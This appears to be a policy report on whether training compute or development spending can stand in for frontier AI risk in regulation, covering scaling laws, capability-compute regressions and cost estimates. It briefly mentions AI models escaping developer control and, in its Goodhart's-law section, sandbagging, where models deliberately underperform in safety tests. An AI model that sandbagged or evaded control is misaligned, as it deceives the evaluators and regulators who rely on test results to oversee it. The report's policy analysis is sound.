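# AI Model Capability and Development Cost: Can Regulators Use Spending as a Proxy?

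## Why regulators need a proxy, and what it stands for

Governments that regulate advanced AI usually reserve their strictest duties for a small number of models. They are concerned about general-purpose systems, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, that might help someone break into computer networks or build a biological weapon, or that might escape their developers' control. Most AI models pose no such danger, so a law needs a rule to identify the few that might. The usual rule is a threshold, a fixed value above which extra duties apply. It may be set for the computing power used to make a model, the money its developer spent on it, or the developer's revenue. Each of these is a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for what the regulator cares about, which is harder to measure.

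One problem with testing every model and regulating the dangerous ones is that test results come too late for some duties. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which a working group wrote at the request of Governor Gavin Newsom, points out that different quantities become known at different times. A developer can estimate computing power while still drawing up the budget. Test results are available only once the model exists, and its effects on the public are known only after release. A regulator who wants a developer to guard a model against theft during training, for example, has to know before training starts which models the duty covers.

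Good testing also takes time and specialists, and both are scarce. According to *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), outside evaluators rarely get more than a few weeks with a model and often get only days, whereas certification in aviation or nuclear power takes months. A clean result is also limited evidence. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, a law journal article, notes that it is much harder to show that a model lacks a capability than to show that it has one. Regulators therefore need an early, inexpensive way to decide which models to test.

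### From money to harm

Spending can serve as a proxy for risk only if each link in a chain holds: money buys computing, computing used for training produces capability, and capability creates risk. Capability means what the model can do, which developers usually measure with benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks). According to Heim and Koessler's *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), more computing lowers a model's "loss", the size of its prediction errors, and lower loss tends to go with greater capability. They defend computing power as a regulatory measure but call it a very crude proxy for risk, because none of these correlations is perfect. Spending is even less direct, since it is linked to risk through the computing it buys.

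Any link can fail while the others hold. The first, between spending and computing, changes over time. Heim and Koessler cite an estimate that the computing a dollar buys from machine-learning chips doubles about every 2.1 years, so a fixed sum pays for a larger training run each year. Discounts and how busy a developer keeps its chips also affect how large a run a given sum pays for.

The link from computing to capability fails less predictably. Loss falls fairly smoothly as training grows, but particular abilities can seem to arrive all at once. The law journal article cites GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model. Its smaller versions scored close to zero on arithmetic, and performance jumped at about 2 × 10²² operations. Some researchers blame the scoring, since a test that accepts only exact answers hides gradual improvement. They may well be right, but if a harmful task requires the exact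 answer, the all-or-nothing score is the relevant one for a regulator. Better methods also weaken the link. The same article cites research in which improved algorithms had the same effect as doubling the amount of computing every nine months.

A model's risk depends on other people as well as on its capability. Heim and Koessler list several factors that affect it: whether AI helps attackers more than defenders, how many malicious actors there are and how capable they are, and how well institutions cope with an attack. Two models with identical test scores can therefore carry quite different risks, for instance if one is available only through a monitored service and anyone can download the other.

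### Counting the operations

Training compute, the middle quantity in the chain, is the total number of arithmetic operations that computers carry out to train a model. It is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), whereas a chip's speed is measured in operations per second.

For a language model, engineers estimate it with a simple approximation:

C = 6 × N × D

Here C is training compute in FLOP, N is the number of parameters (the adjustable numerical values inside the model) and D is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) that the model processes in training. The six is the approximate number of operations the computer performs per parameter for each token. It uses about two to make a prediction, one multiplication and one addition, and about four more to work out how the parameter should change.

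Suppose a developer plans to train a model with 100 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens of text. Training compute is then C = 6 × 10¹¹ × 10¹³ = 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The EU's AI Act presumes "systemic risk" above 10²⁵ FLOP, so this model falls below the threshold. If the developer doubles only the amount of text, the total rises to 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP and exceeds it. Both inputs appear in the training plan, so the developer can calculate the total months before training begins.

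Multiplying the number of chips by their speed and running time gives the same total. Heim and Koessler calculate that an Nvidia A100, a common training chip of a few years ago, performs about 1.9 × 10²⁰ operations in a week at its rated speed. Ten thousand of them, working at 40 per cent of that speed, would finish the smaller run in about eight weeks. Heim and Koessler estimate that a run of 10²⁵ operations costs about $7 million, which implies about $4 million for the smaller run. They assumed a low rental price for newer chips, and their estimate covers only the computing for the final training run, which produces the released model. It excludes staff and earlier experiments.

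The approximation covers only pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns from a large body of data. Compute for later stages has to be counted separately. For a "sparse" model, which uses only some of its parameters for any one token, N must be the number of parameters used per token. A regulator who used the model's advertised size instead would overstate its training compute, perhaps several times over.

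### Two ways to be wrong

A threshold on any proxy leads to two kinds of error. It can catch a harmless model, whose developer then pays for tests and paperwork that protect nobody, or miss a dangerous one, which then goes unexamined. A lower threshold misses fewer dangerous models but catches more harmless ones. Only a better proxy reduces both errors at once.

The number of harmless models that a threshold catches can grow quickly. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* reports that only two models had used more than 10²³ FLOP of training compute in 2017, and that more than 200 had by the time the article appeared. A threshold can also miss dangerous models. The article's example is MegaSyn, a drug-discovery tool that designs molecules. Researchers reversed its goal so that it looked for the most toxic compounds instead of the least, and in under six hours it produced tens of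 thousands of candidates, including some known chemical agents. Specialised tools like this can need so little compute that no practical threshold for general-purpose models would cover them. Heim and Koessler accept this and leave such tools partly to other rules.

When a threshold catches a model it shouldn't, the harm depends on what the law then requires. Registering the model takes the developer a form and some staff time, but a ban on release may deprive the public of a useful product. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) defends cost and compute thresholds for duties like registration, where a false alarm does little damage, but that defence does not extend to bans on release.

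### Goodhart's law

Beyond the errors caused by imperfect correlation, a further problem begins once people know that the number has consequences. In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart described how monetary statistics became unreliable after central banks adopted them as targets, a history that *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) retells. Marilyn Strathern gave Goodhart's law its familiar wording in 1997: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

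AI benchmarks already suffer from this. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) describes developers training on public data that contains the test questions, publishing selected results, or tuning a model to please its raters, so that the score reflects the effort put into raising it. Developers have commercial reasons to raise scores, but a law that attached duties to high scores would give them a reason to lower some. Heim and Koessler warn of models that deliberately underperform in tests, which researchers call sandbagging.

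Training compute is harder to fake. Heim and Koessler argue that a developer who simply uses less of it, with the same methods, gets a weaker model, and a weaker model is presumably less of a worry. The weak point is "with the same methods". *Beyond Training* (2026) reports four techniques, which Pistillo and Villalobos identified, for reaching frontier capability (that of the most advanced models of the day) while staying under a compute threshold:

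- fine-tuning (further training) of a smaller model that already exists
- reusing components of earlier models
- expanding an existing model into a larger one
- spending more computing each time the finished model answers a question

Heim and Koessler class gradual efficiency gains as natural progress rather than evasion. That distinction is fair for assigning blame, but it makes little difference to the regulator, because in either case a model with worrying capabilities falls below the threshold.

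In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) prove that the effect of optimising a measure depends on how often it differs very widely from the true goal, that is, on the tail of the discrepancy's distribution. In the weak form of the law, pushing the measure further becomes useless for the goal. In the strong form it does harm, and long-tailed discrepancies favour that result. The theorem is not about AI legislation, but it suggests paying attention to rare, large gaps between compute and capability. Small savings in compute at a small loss of capability would leave a threshold roughly intact, but a rare method that saves most of the compute and gives up almost no capability would be far more damaging, and a threshold rewards developers for finding it.

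### A first filter or a final decision

*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) distinguishes three kinds of threshold that a regulator can set, based on compute, capability or risk, and argues that they are not substitutes for one another. A compute threshold is an amount of training compute, and the paper would use it only to identify models that warrant a closer look. A capability threshold is a level of ability, such as being able to give working instructions for a biological weapon, at which a developer must add safety measures or pause. A risk threshold is a direct limit on how severe and how likely harm may be.

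Other industries use risk thresholds. In American aviation, for example, the probability of a failure that prevents continued safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. Koessler and colleagues consider risk thresholds the ideal basis for decisions about AI too, but think nobody can yet apply them with confidence because estimates of AI risk are too unreliable. They advise companies to set risk thresholds, use them to help choose capability thresholds, and rely mainly on the capability thresholds. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) notes that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind tie their own safeguards to capability, whereas regulators have used training compute.

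This division of labour exists because deciding which models to examine is different from deciding what safeguards a given model needs. A crude proxy works tolerably well for the first decision. Heim and Koessler propose that the cruder the measure, the less burdensome and less final its consequences should be. Crossing a compute threshold might oblige a developer to notify the regulator, run tests and protect the model's files from theft. The test results should then determine whether the developer must restrict access or hold back the release. They compare this with the US Environmental Protection Agency's ecological risk assessments, in which a contaminant above a set concentration leads to a fuller study. The EU's AI Act is similar in one respect, since a developer whose model exceeds the compute threshold may still try to show that it poses no systemic risk.

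*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) quotes the AI researcher Sara Hooker, a sharp critic of compute thresholds, who judges that the relationship between compute and risk is "highly uncertain and rapidly changing" and that fixed thresholds are likely to fail. Supporters reply that they want thresholds only as a filter. Later tests can clear a harmless model that the filter caught, but nobody runs those tests on a dangerous model that it missed. Regulators therefore need either a cautiously low threshold or another way to include models below it. Under the AI Act, the European Commission can designate a model on other grounds, and a scientific panel can alert the Commission to models below the threshold.

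### What to ask of a proxy

A proxy for this purpose should first be tied to capability, and second be known before training. The measures most closely tied to capability tend to do worst on the second requirement. Test results are more informative about a model than its training compute, but they come too late to govern how the developer trains it. Planned compute and planned spending are both available in time.

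A proxy should also be verifiable by someone other than the developer. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* describes an earlier New York rule on AI that let companies decide for themselves whether it covered them, and very many decided that it did not. Compute is fairly easy to verify because cloud companies already bill by the chip-hour. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) describes how an auditor can estimate FLOP from those bills by assuming a standard rate of chip use. Spending should be at least as easy to audit, but the California report says it is difficult to compare across developers, and that training compute is preferable if a regulator must use a measure of this kind.

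How hard a proxy is to game depends on how much a developer loses by evading it. A developer that uses less compute usually gives up some capability. It loses almost nothing by deliberately failing a test, and may lose even less by moving an expense to another budget line.

Finally, the proxy should put little burden on small developers, who lack the lawyers and testing staff of a large company. Compute and spending both work for now, since only well-funded organisations can pay for the largest training runs. But the California report warns against thresholds based on general company size, because they could miss firms with few employees and very capable models. It cites the Chinese developer DeepSeek as proof that a small company can build an influential model. A spending threshold that exempts small developers will also exempt such a company if it trains its models cheaply.

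## Measuring how closely capability follows training compute

A compute threshold makes sense only if models trained with more compute can generally do more. Researchers have tested this in controlled experiments, where one team trains a series of models that differ mainly in scale, and in surveys of models that companies have released. Capability tracks compute very closely in the experiments and much more loosely in the surveys. The surveys are closer to what a regulator faces, because a regulator has to compare models from many developers who work differently.

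### Scaling laws

The experiments produced what the field calls scaling laws. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI found that a language model's loss, or prediction error, falls along a power law as training compute grows:

log(error) = a + b × log(compute)

The constant b is negative, so multiplying compute by a given factor cuts the error by a fixed proportion. If b were −0.05, each tenfold increase in compute would cut the remaining error by about 11 per cent.

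In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind separated the two things that a developer buys with compute, the number of parameters N and the number of training tokens D:

loss = F + A / N^α + B / D^β

F is error that no amount of training removes, and researchers fit the remaining constants to experimental results. Since training compute is 6 × N × D, a developer can use the same amount of compute to train a large model on little text or a small model on a lot. The two models will generally end up with different losses, but a FLOP threshold treats them the same.

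Regulators have little direct interest in loss; they want to know what a model can do. Test scores change less smoothly than loss because they have a floor and a ceiling. They stay near chance until a model is large enough, then climb steeply, and flatten as they approach 100 per cent. Denain (2025), in *Accuracy increases with estimated training compute*, found this pattern on GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard multiple-choice science questions. Most models trained with less than 10²⁴ FLOP did little better than chance, and above that level scores rose by about 12 percentage points for every tenfold increase in compute. On MATH Level 5, a set of difficult competition problems, the gain was about 17 points, with much more scatter. *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (2025) presents a simple law that relates training FLOP directly to benchmark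 accuracy, without using loss.

### Models that share a recipe

Training a series of models to measure scaling is expensive. In *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (2024), Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto instead used 77 models that others had already released. These came from 21 families. A family is a set of models that one developer trained in much the same way at several sizes, such as Meta's Llama 2 with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters.

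They collected each model's scores on eight benchmarks and looked for the weighted averages that captured most of the differences between models. A single average, which they read as general capability, captured nearly 80 per cent of the variation, and three captured about 97 per cent. They then plotted general capability against the logarithm of training compute, one family at a time. In each of the twelve families they show, the points lie close to a straight line, which accounts for more than 90 per cent of the variation in general capability (an R² above 0.9). Many families contain only three to five sizes, and so few points can fit a line closely by chance. But the same pattern appeared across the families, including some trained mainly on computer code or on many languages.

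The lines differ a good deal between families, even for two families from the same company. At 10²³ FLOP, the fitted line for Meta's Llama 2 gives a capability of 0.12 on the scale that Ruan and colleagues use, while the line for OPT, an older Meta family, gives −0.15. On its own line, OPT would need more than a hundred times as much compute to reach 0.12, though this multiple is rough because no OPT model is anywhere near that large. Compute predicts capability very well when the training recipe is known, but a regulator setting a single threshold for the whole industry has to do so without knowing the recipe.

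### A regression on 809 models

Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, measured how much a model's recipe affects its capability. They gathered 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025, most from a public leaderboard of downloadable models. They measured capability with MMLU-Pro, a broad multiple-choice test of academic knowledge and reasoning, and corrected the scores for guessing. They estimated training compute as 6 × N × D, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens.

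A score cannot pass 100 per cent, so they converted each one into log-odds, the natural logarithm of the score divided by what is left of 100 per cent. A score of 50 per cent has log-odds of zero, since 50 divided by 50 is 1. On this scale the S-shaped curve becomes a straight line, and the regression is:

log-odds of score = constant + 0.789 × log₁₀(compute) + period effect + developer effect + remainder

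The period effect measures progress that all developers share, such as published improvements in method. The developer effect, the "secret sauce" of the title, measures how much better one company's models do than others' at the same compute and in the same period. The remainder is whatever the equation does not explain about an individual model.

Ten times the compute raises log₁₀(compute) by one, which adds 0.789 to the log-odds and so multiplies the odds by e^0.789, or about 2.2. A model that scores 50 per cent has odds of 1 to 1. After the increase its odds are 2.2 to 1, which gives a score of about 69 per cent (2.2 divided by 3.2). The same increase takes a model from 10 to about 20 per cent, or from 90 to about 95 per cent. Doubling the compute takes a model from 50 to about 56 per cent.

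The estimate is not very precise. Its standard error is 0.19, which gives a rough 95 per cent range of 0.4 to 1.2, so the model that started at 50 per cent could finish anywhere between 60 and 76. The coefficient also depends on which models are included. Among models from ten major developers, it is 1.10 for the 61 smaller ones and 0.47 for the 61 larger ones. A coefficient of 0.47 would take a model from 50 per cent to only about 61. The lower figure may reflect diminishing returns for large models, or random error in their compute estimates, which would make the effect of compute look smaller than it is. Thresholds for frontier models apply to large models, so the lower coefficient is more relevant.

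Developers differ widely in how efficiently they use training compute. Mertens and colleagues estimate that DeepSeek gets 2.3 times as much out of each operation as a typical small developer, and Microsoft about 60 times as much. The possible reasons they give include good data, careful engineering and the use of "teacher" models, which are stronger models whose outputs a developer uses to train a weaker one. Calculating 6 × N × D for the weaker model leaves out the compute used to train the teacher, so some of the apparent efficiency may come from that uncounted compute.

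### Two percentages that are easy to confuse

Mertens and colleagues report that training compute explains about 32 per cent of the variation in performance across all 809 models. This seems to contradict their other result, that compute accounts for 88 per cent of the fitted score of OpenAI's GPT-4.5, the best model of the final period. The share was 77 per cent for Meta's Llama 2 70B, the best model of the first period.

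The study attributes 32 per cent of the differences in capability among models to compute, 14 per cent to developers and about 7 per cent to the release period. The remaining 47 per cent is unexplained. Newer models tend to use more compute, so the share attributed to compute or release period depends on which enters the calculation first. The study therefore uses the Shapley method, which averages the results over every possible order. Among the 122 models from major developers, compute's share rises to 45 per cent.

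The 88 per cent figure describes how one extreme model, GPT-4.5, reached its score. Mertens and colleagues put its training compute at nearly 5,000 times that of Llama 2 70B. By their estimates, shared progress was equivalent to only a 7.5-fold increase in compute, and the most efficient developer's methods to about a 60-fold increase, so compute accounts for most of GPT-4.5's score.

Efficiency varies widely among ordinary models, though, even within one company. After allowing for developer and release period, Mertens and colleagues find that a model at the 90th percentile of efficiency uses its compute 41 times as effectively as one at the 10th. That gap is about 1.3 in log-odds, so two models from the same developer, trained at about the same time with the same compute, could score 35 and 65 per cent. On MATH Level 5, the efficiency gap is 186-fold.

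A fivefold difference in compute between two models corresponds to a difference of only 0.55 in log-odds, which an ordinary difference in efficiency can easily cancel. A 5,000-fold difference corresponds to 2.9, more than twice the gap between efficient and inefficient models from the same developer. Compute therefore usually separates very large models from very small ones, but it is a poor guide to which of two models trained with similar compute is more capable. A threshold at 10²⁵ FLOP will seldom group a chatbot that runs on a phone with frontier models, but a model just above the threshold may well be less capable than one just below it.

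The makeup of the sample also lowers the 32 per cent figure. Many of the leaderboard's entries are fine-tuned versions of the same base models, and 211 base models account for 770 entries. Mertens and colleagues generally assign each version the training compute of its base model, so compute cannot explain differences between versions of the same base model. A survey with one entry per base model might well show a stronger link.

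The 77 and 88 per cent, like any figure for compute's share of a score, depend on the unit in which compute is measured, because a logarithm has no natural zero. If researchers count compute in units of 10²¹ FLOP instead of single operations, the compute term shrinks and the constant grows to compensate, although the models are the same. The change from one model to another does not depend on the unit, so it is a better basis for testing the result.

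### Testing the frontier result

The MMLU-Pro score rose from 30.2 per cent for Llama 2 70B to 84.6 per cent for GPT-4.5, a gain of about 2.5 in log-odds. Mertens and colleagues attribute 2.9 to greater compute, which is more than the whole gain, 0.7 to shared progress and 0.3 to the developer. They subtract 1.3 because GPT-4.5 did worse than expected for a model of its size. (The figures are rounded.)

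The result depends heavily on GPT-4.5's training compute, which OpenAI has not published. Mertens and colleagues use about 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP, a figure they calculate from outside estimates on the website LifeArchitect.ai and describe as very uncertain. In September 2026, Epoch AI, a nonprofit institute that keeps the largest public database of AI training runs, estimated that the largest known run of any model, xAI's Grok 4, used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, or one-eighth as much.

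Evidence about the hardware also suggests a lower number. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI trained GPT-4.5 on between 40,000 and 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips for between 90 and 165 days. An H100 is rated at roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second for this kind of work. If the chips achieved 40 per cent of that, a common assumption, the low ends of both ranges give about 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP and the high ends about 5.7 × 10²⁶. The higher total is a seventh of the study's figure. A separate Epoch AI list of large models gives 6.4 × 10²⁵ for GPT-4.5, but Epoch AI includes that number among those it inferred from benchmark scores, so it is not independent evidence of how scores relate to compute.

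The table below shows how much of the gain compute would account for in the regression under each figure. The calculations keep the coefficient at 0.789, although refitting the regression with a different value for GPT-4.5 would change it slightly.

| Assumed training compute of GPT-4.5 | Gain from compute (log-odds) | Share of the total gain |
|---|---|---|
| 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP (Mertens and colleagues) | 2.9 | 115% |
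| 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP (largest known run of any model) | 2.2 | 87% |
| 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP (low end of the hardware estimate) | 1.7 | 68% |
| 6.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP (inferred from benchmark scores) | 1.5 | 59% |

Compute is still the largest contributor in every row. The lower compute estimates also reduce GPT-4.5's penalty for poor efficiency from 1.3 to about 0.7 in the second row and to zero in the last, so much of that penalty may come from an inflated estimate of compute.

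Mertens and colleagues ran their own check by removing every model whose figures came from LifeArchitect.ai, which left 793. The best remaining model was DeepSeek V3, which scored 73.2 per cent. They again found that greater compute contributed most, at 1.5 in log-odds. The total they print for this comparison is 2.5, the same as in the main analysis. That cannot be right, because the four contributions add up to 1.2 and the two scores imply a gain of about 1.8.

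A bigger problem is that the study overstates the training compute of DeepSeek V3, which it puts at about 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP. According to DeepSeek's technical report, the model has 671 billion parameters, uses 37 billion of them per token, and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. The study's figure matches the standard estimate, 6 × parameters × training tokens, with all 671 billion parameters counted. Because V3 is a sparse model, only the 37 billion used per token should count, which gives about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, or one-eighteenth of the study's figure. This would also explain why V3 is missing from Epoch AI's list of models above 10²⁵ FLOP.

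With that correction, compute contributes a little under 0.5 of the 1.8, or about a quarter. A full correction would redo the count for every sparse model in the sample and refit the regression, which might also change the coefficient. Still, the check was meant to show that the frontier result holds without outside estimates, and it now suggests that better methods, not scale, produced most of the gain in the best downloadable model. The claim that compute explains 80 to 90 per cent of performance at the frontier may hold for GPT-4.5, but it rests on very few models, and the compute figure for the most important one is a guess.

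The study also leaves out reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before they answer. Mertens and colleagues excluded ten, including OpenAI's o1, because they had no data on the compute these models use while answering. When they added the ten back, the variance shares stayed the same and frontier progress depended less on scale, though scale was still the largest factor. This check provides little evidence about the current frontier, because all ten models were released before April 2025 and reasoning models have since come to dominate the frontier.

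### What a given amount of compute can reach

A regression of this kind describes the typical model. For some duties, the regulator needs to know how capable a model might become after others fine-tune it, which depends on the top of the range. In *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) estimated the score that only 2 per cent of fine-tuned models exceed at each level of pre-training compute. They used about 5,000 existing results and 2,000 new ones on six benchmarks. At 10²⁴ FLOP, that score is about 56 per cent on MMLU-Pro, 54 per cent on MATH Level 5 and 83 per cent on IFEval, a test of following instructions.

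The upper edge of the fine-tuned scores almost always rises with compute. The scores of base models, which developers have not yet fine-tuned, follow compute less consistently, and a larger base model quite often scores lower than a smaller one. This helps the case for a compute threshold, because a law that applies before release has to allow for what a model could do after further work as well as what it does when pre-training ends.

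Zhang and colleagues then tested whether the edge stays the same over time by fitting it to models from one period and checking it against models from the next. On four of the six benchmarks, the share of newer models below the edge was within two percentage points of the intended 98 per cent. On MATH Level 5, more than the expected 2 per cent of newer models scored above the edge, because developers kept getting better mathematical results from the same compute.

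This test is less demanding than it sounds. Only 2 per cent of models should be above the line, so an error of two percentage points could mean that twice as many are. The later periods last only three months each, and stability over a quarter doesn't guarantee stability over a year. To avoid extrapolating, Zhang and colleagues also restricted the comparison to amounts of compute that the earlier models had already covered. The test therefore doesn't show how well the line predicts runs larger than any before them, which a frontier threshold has to deal with. Using compute to draw the line reduced its average error from 3.6 percentage points to 2.2, a moderate improvement.

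### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Any single benchmark loses its value once the best models approach full marks, which makes it hard to compare models released years apart. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, joined 38 benchmarks into one scale, and the method underlies the Epoch Capabilities Index. They assume that each model has a capability C and each benchmark a difficulty D, and that the expected score follows an S-shaped curve:

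score = σ(α × (C − D))

The function σ turns any number into a value between 0 and 1, and α sets how sharply scores rise on that benchmark. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50 per cent. A computer then searches for the values of C, D and α that best reproduce 1,324 scores from 179 models. Two models that never took the same test can still be compared if other models link their tests. The calculation uses neither compute nor release dates, so any relation between compute and the estimated capabilities comes from the scores.

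Ho and colleagues found that capability rises roughly linearly with the logarithm of training compute, as Ruan and colleagues had found with fewer benchmarks. To separate the effect of compute from that of better methods, they measured the slope within three Llama families of four models each. On average across the families, ten times the compute adds about 0.39 units of capability. On the same scale, GPT-4 scores 1.60 and GPT-5 scores 2.65.

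The average slope implies that GPT-4's recipe would have needed about 500 times the compute GPT-4 used to match GPT-5, though the slopes of the three families differ enough that the estimate ranges from about 200 times to about 6,000. Epoch AI puts GPT-4 at 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and 500 times that would be some twenty times the largest known training run. Better methods must therefore have supplied a large part of the gain. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) argues that GPT-5's final training run was smaller than GPT-4.5's because OpenAI had put its effort into reasoning training.

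The published index uses larger numbers, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet set at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. The next table gives Epoch AI's index scores and compute estimates for six models. It includes only models whose compute Epoch AI estimated from technical details, hardware or remarks about cost, not from test scores.

| Model | Date in the index | Training compute (FLOP) | Index score (range) |
|---|---|---|---|
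| DeepSeek-V2 | May 2024 | 1.0 × 10²⁴ | 125.5 (116–129) |
| Qwen2.5-72B | September 2024 | 7.9 × 10²⁴ | 129.3 (120–132) |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | 125.8 (115–133) |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 3.4 × 10²⁵ | 141.6 (138–143) |
| Llama 3.1-405B | July 2024 | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | 127.7 (115–131) |
| Grok 3 | April 2025 | 4.6 × 10²⁶ | 138.7 (134–141) |

Six models are too few to estimate a correlation, but they show how large the exceptions can be. DeepSeek-V2, released fourteen months after GPT-4, matches its score with about a twentieth of the compute. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scores 14 points higher than Llama 3.1-405B with a similar amount of compute. The Claude score comes from a setting in which the model reasons at length before answering, and its compute is a rough estimate based on Anthropic's comments on cost, with a range of 1.1 × 10²⁵ to 1.0 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Grok 3 scores no higher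 than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, although it used more than four times as much compute as even the top of that range.

Larger surveys of the leading models support the same conclusion. Epoch AI's article on GPT-5 notes that most state-of-the-art models from the two and a half years after GPT-4 used less than three times its training compute. The largest training runs grew about fivefold a year over the same period, so the models with the most compute were often not the best. According to Ho and colleagues, every model that advanced the frontier of capability between October 2024 and late 2025 was a reasoning model, the type that Mertens and colleagues left out.

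Epoch AI warns that the index can give a low score to a highly specialised model that is very good in its own field, and that developers can tune their models to well-known benchmarks. Some evidence suggests that developers of downloadable models do this more, which would make their models look more efficient than they are. A general index is also a poor guide to any single dangerous skill. Ho and colleagues found that Anthropic's Claude models did worse than their overall capability predicted on a test involving images but better at coding, which would matter far more to a regulator worried about cyberattacks.

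Epoch AI notes that general capability correlates strongly with both training compute and release date. Newer models tend to have more compute and better methods, so in a simple plot of capability against compute, some of the gains from better methods look like gains from compute. Researchers can separate the two effects by comparing models that share a training recipe or by controlling for release period, but both approaches require compute figures for each model.

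### What developers do not disclose

Most of those figures aren't public for current frontier models. Leading American developers now seldom publish the parameter and token counts, or the chip counts and running times, that an outsider could use to calculate training compute. In a discussion of the index's launch, Epoch AI said it has much less compute data for closed models, especially recent ones.

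Epoch AI identified 33 models that probably exceed 10²⁵ FLOP of training compute and another 22 that it could not confidently rule out. Its list gives no compute figure for several of the most important models, including OpenAI's o1 and o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. It includes them because they perform well and their developers own enough chips.

For some other closed models, Epoch AI estimates training compute from benchmark scores. It fits a curve to models whose compute is known, finds the amount of compute that corresponds to the closed model's scores, and takes the median across several benchmarks. When it tested this method on models with known compute, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average, and by as much as a factor of five in the worse cases. The estimates are reasonable for deciding whether a model is probably above a threshold. But using them to show that capability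 follows compute would be circular, because Epoch AI assumes that relationship when it calculates them.

In September 2026, the largest known training run was still that of Grok 4, which xAI had released more than a year earlier. Later models may well have used more compute, but Epoch AI lacks the public evidence to confirm it. Nobody outside the companies can therefore repeat the analysis by Mertens and colleagues on the current leading models, or tell whether the coefficient of 0.47 for large models has changed.

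Unlike these researchers, a regulator can legally require developers, who know how much compute they used, to report it. The three figures for GPT-4.5 differ by a factor of about 60, and a legal threshold at 10²⁶ FLOP would fall between them, but OpenAI would know which side the model was on. The lack of data is a bigger problem earlier, when legislators choose the threshold. They have to judge how capable a model trained with 10²⁵ or 10²⁶ FLOP is likely to be, and the public evidence comes largely from smaller, older and more open models than the ones they want to regulate. Mandatory reports would gradually fill that gap, provided that developers measure compute by a common method and the regulator lets researchers compare the figures with test results.

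## Putting a dollar figure on a model

Legislators can also set a threshold in dollars. California's SB 1047, which Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024, set one at $100 million. A regulator who knows a model's exact training compute still can't tell from that alone whether the model crosses such a threshold, because the cost also depends on which chips the developer uses, how well it uses them, what it pays for them, and how much of its other work counts toward the model.

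### From operations to dollars

The conversion has two steps:

chip-hours = training compute / (chip speed × utilisation × 3,600)

cost = chip-hours × price per chip-hour

Utilisation is the share of a chip's rated speed that training achieves. It is well below 100 per cent because chips spend much of their time waiting for data and for each other. The 3,600 converts seconds to hours. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) uses the same formula to price several developers' training runs.

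Suppose a developer trains a model with 10²⁶ FLOP on Nvidia H100 chips at 40 per cent utilisation. Nvidia rates the H100 at 9.89 × 10¹⁴ operations a second for 16-bit numbers, so each chip performs about 1.42 × 10¹⁸ useful operations an hour. The run needs about 70 million chip-hours, or two months on 50,000 chips. The run costs more than $100 million only if each chip-hour costs more than about $1.42.

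In 2026 renting an H100 generally cost more than that. *Какая амортизация GPU?* (2026), a Russian news report whose title means "What GPU depreciation?", cites the price tracker Silicon Data for a January price of just under $2 an hour. By mid-October an index of completed rentals was at $2.74, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026). The same run would have cost about $140 million at the January price and $192 million at the October one.

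The cost also depends on the chip and the number format. Chips work faster on numbers stored in 8 bits than in 16, and some developers now train partly in 8-bit format. Nvidia rates its newer B200 at about 2.25 × 10¹⁵ operations a second in 16-bit format and twice that in 8-bit. The table shows the cost of a run of 10²⁶ FLOP on the H100 and the B200, assuming 40 per cent utilisation in every case. For the H100 in 8-bit format, it uses the speed that Denain and Wu assume for the H800, a version of the chip that Nvidia made for China. The B200 prices come from Silicon Data and rose from just under $5 an hour in January to between $5.50 and $5.80 by August.

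| Chip and number format | Chip-hours | Hourly price at which the run costs $100 million | Cost at January 2026 price | Cost at later 2026 price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100, 16-bit | 70 million | $1.42 | $140 million | $192 million (October) |
| H100, 8-bit | 46 million | $2.18 | $92 million | $126 million (October) |
| B200, 16-bit | 31 million | $3.24 | $154 million | $170–179 million (August) |
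| B200, 8-bit | 15 million | $6.48 | $77 million | $85–90 million (August) |

All four rows describe the same amount of training compute, yet the costs fall on both sides of $100 million. In the second row, the cost passes $100 million within a year only because rents rose. The 8-bit rows probably understate the cost, since developers rarely do every calculation in 8 bits and usually achieve a smaller share of the higher rated speed.

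Utilisation matters as much as price. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, a set of projections about AI companies' computing, assumes 40 per cent utilisation. Denain and Wu assume 15 to 35 per cent for pre-training on the H800, which has slower memory and connections than the H100. They assume much less for reinforcement learning, the main method of reasoning training, because most of that stage consists of generating answers, which uses the chips less fully. Their article gives 5 to 20 per cent for this stage in the main text but 1 to 10 per cent in the appendix, which suggests that outsiders know little about it.

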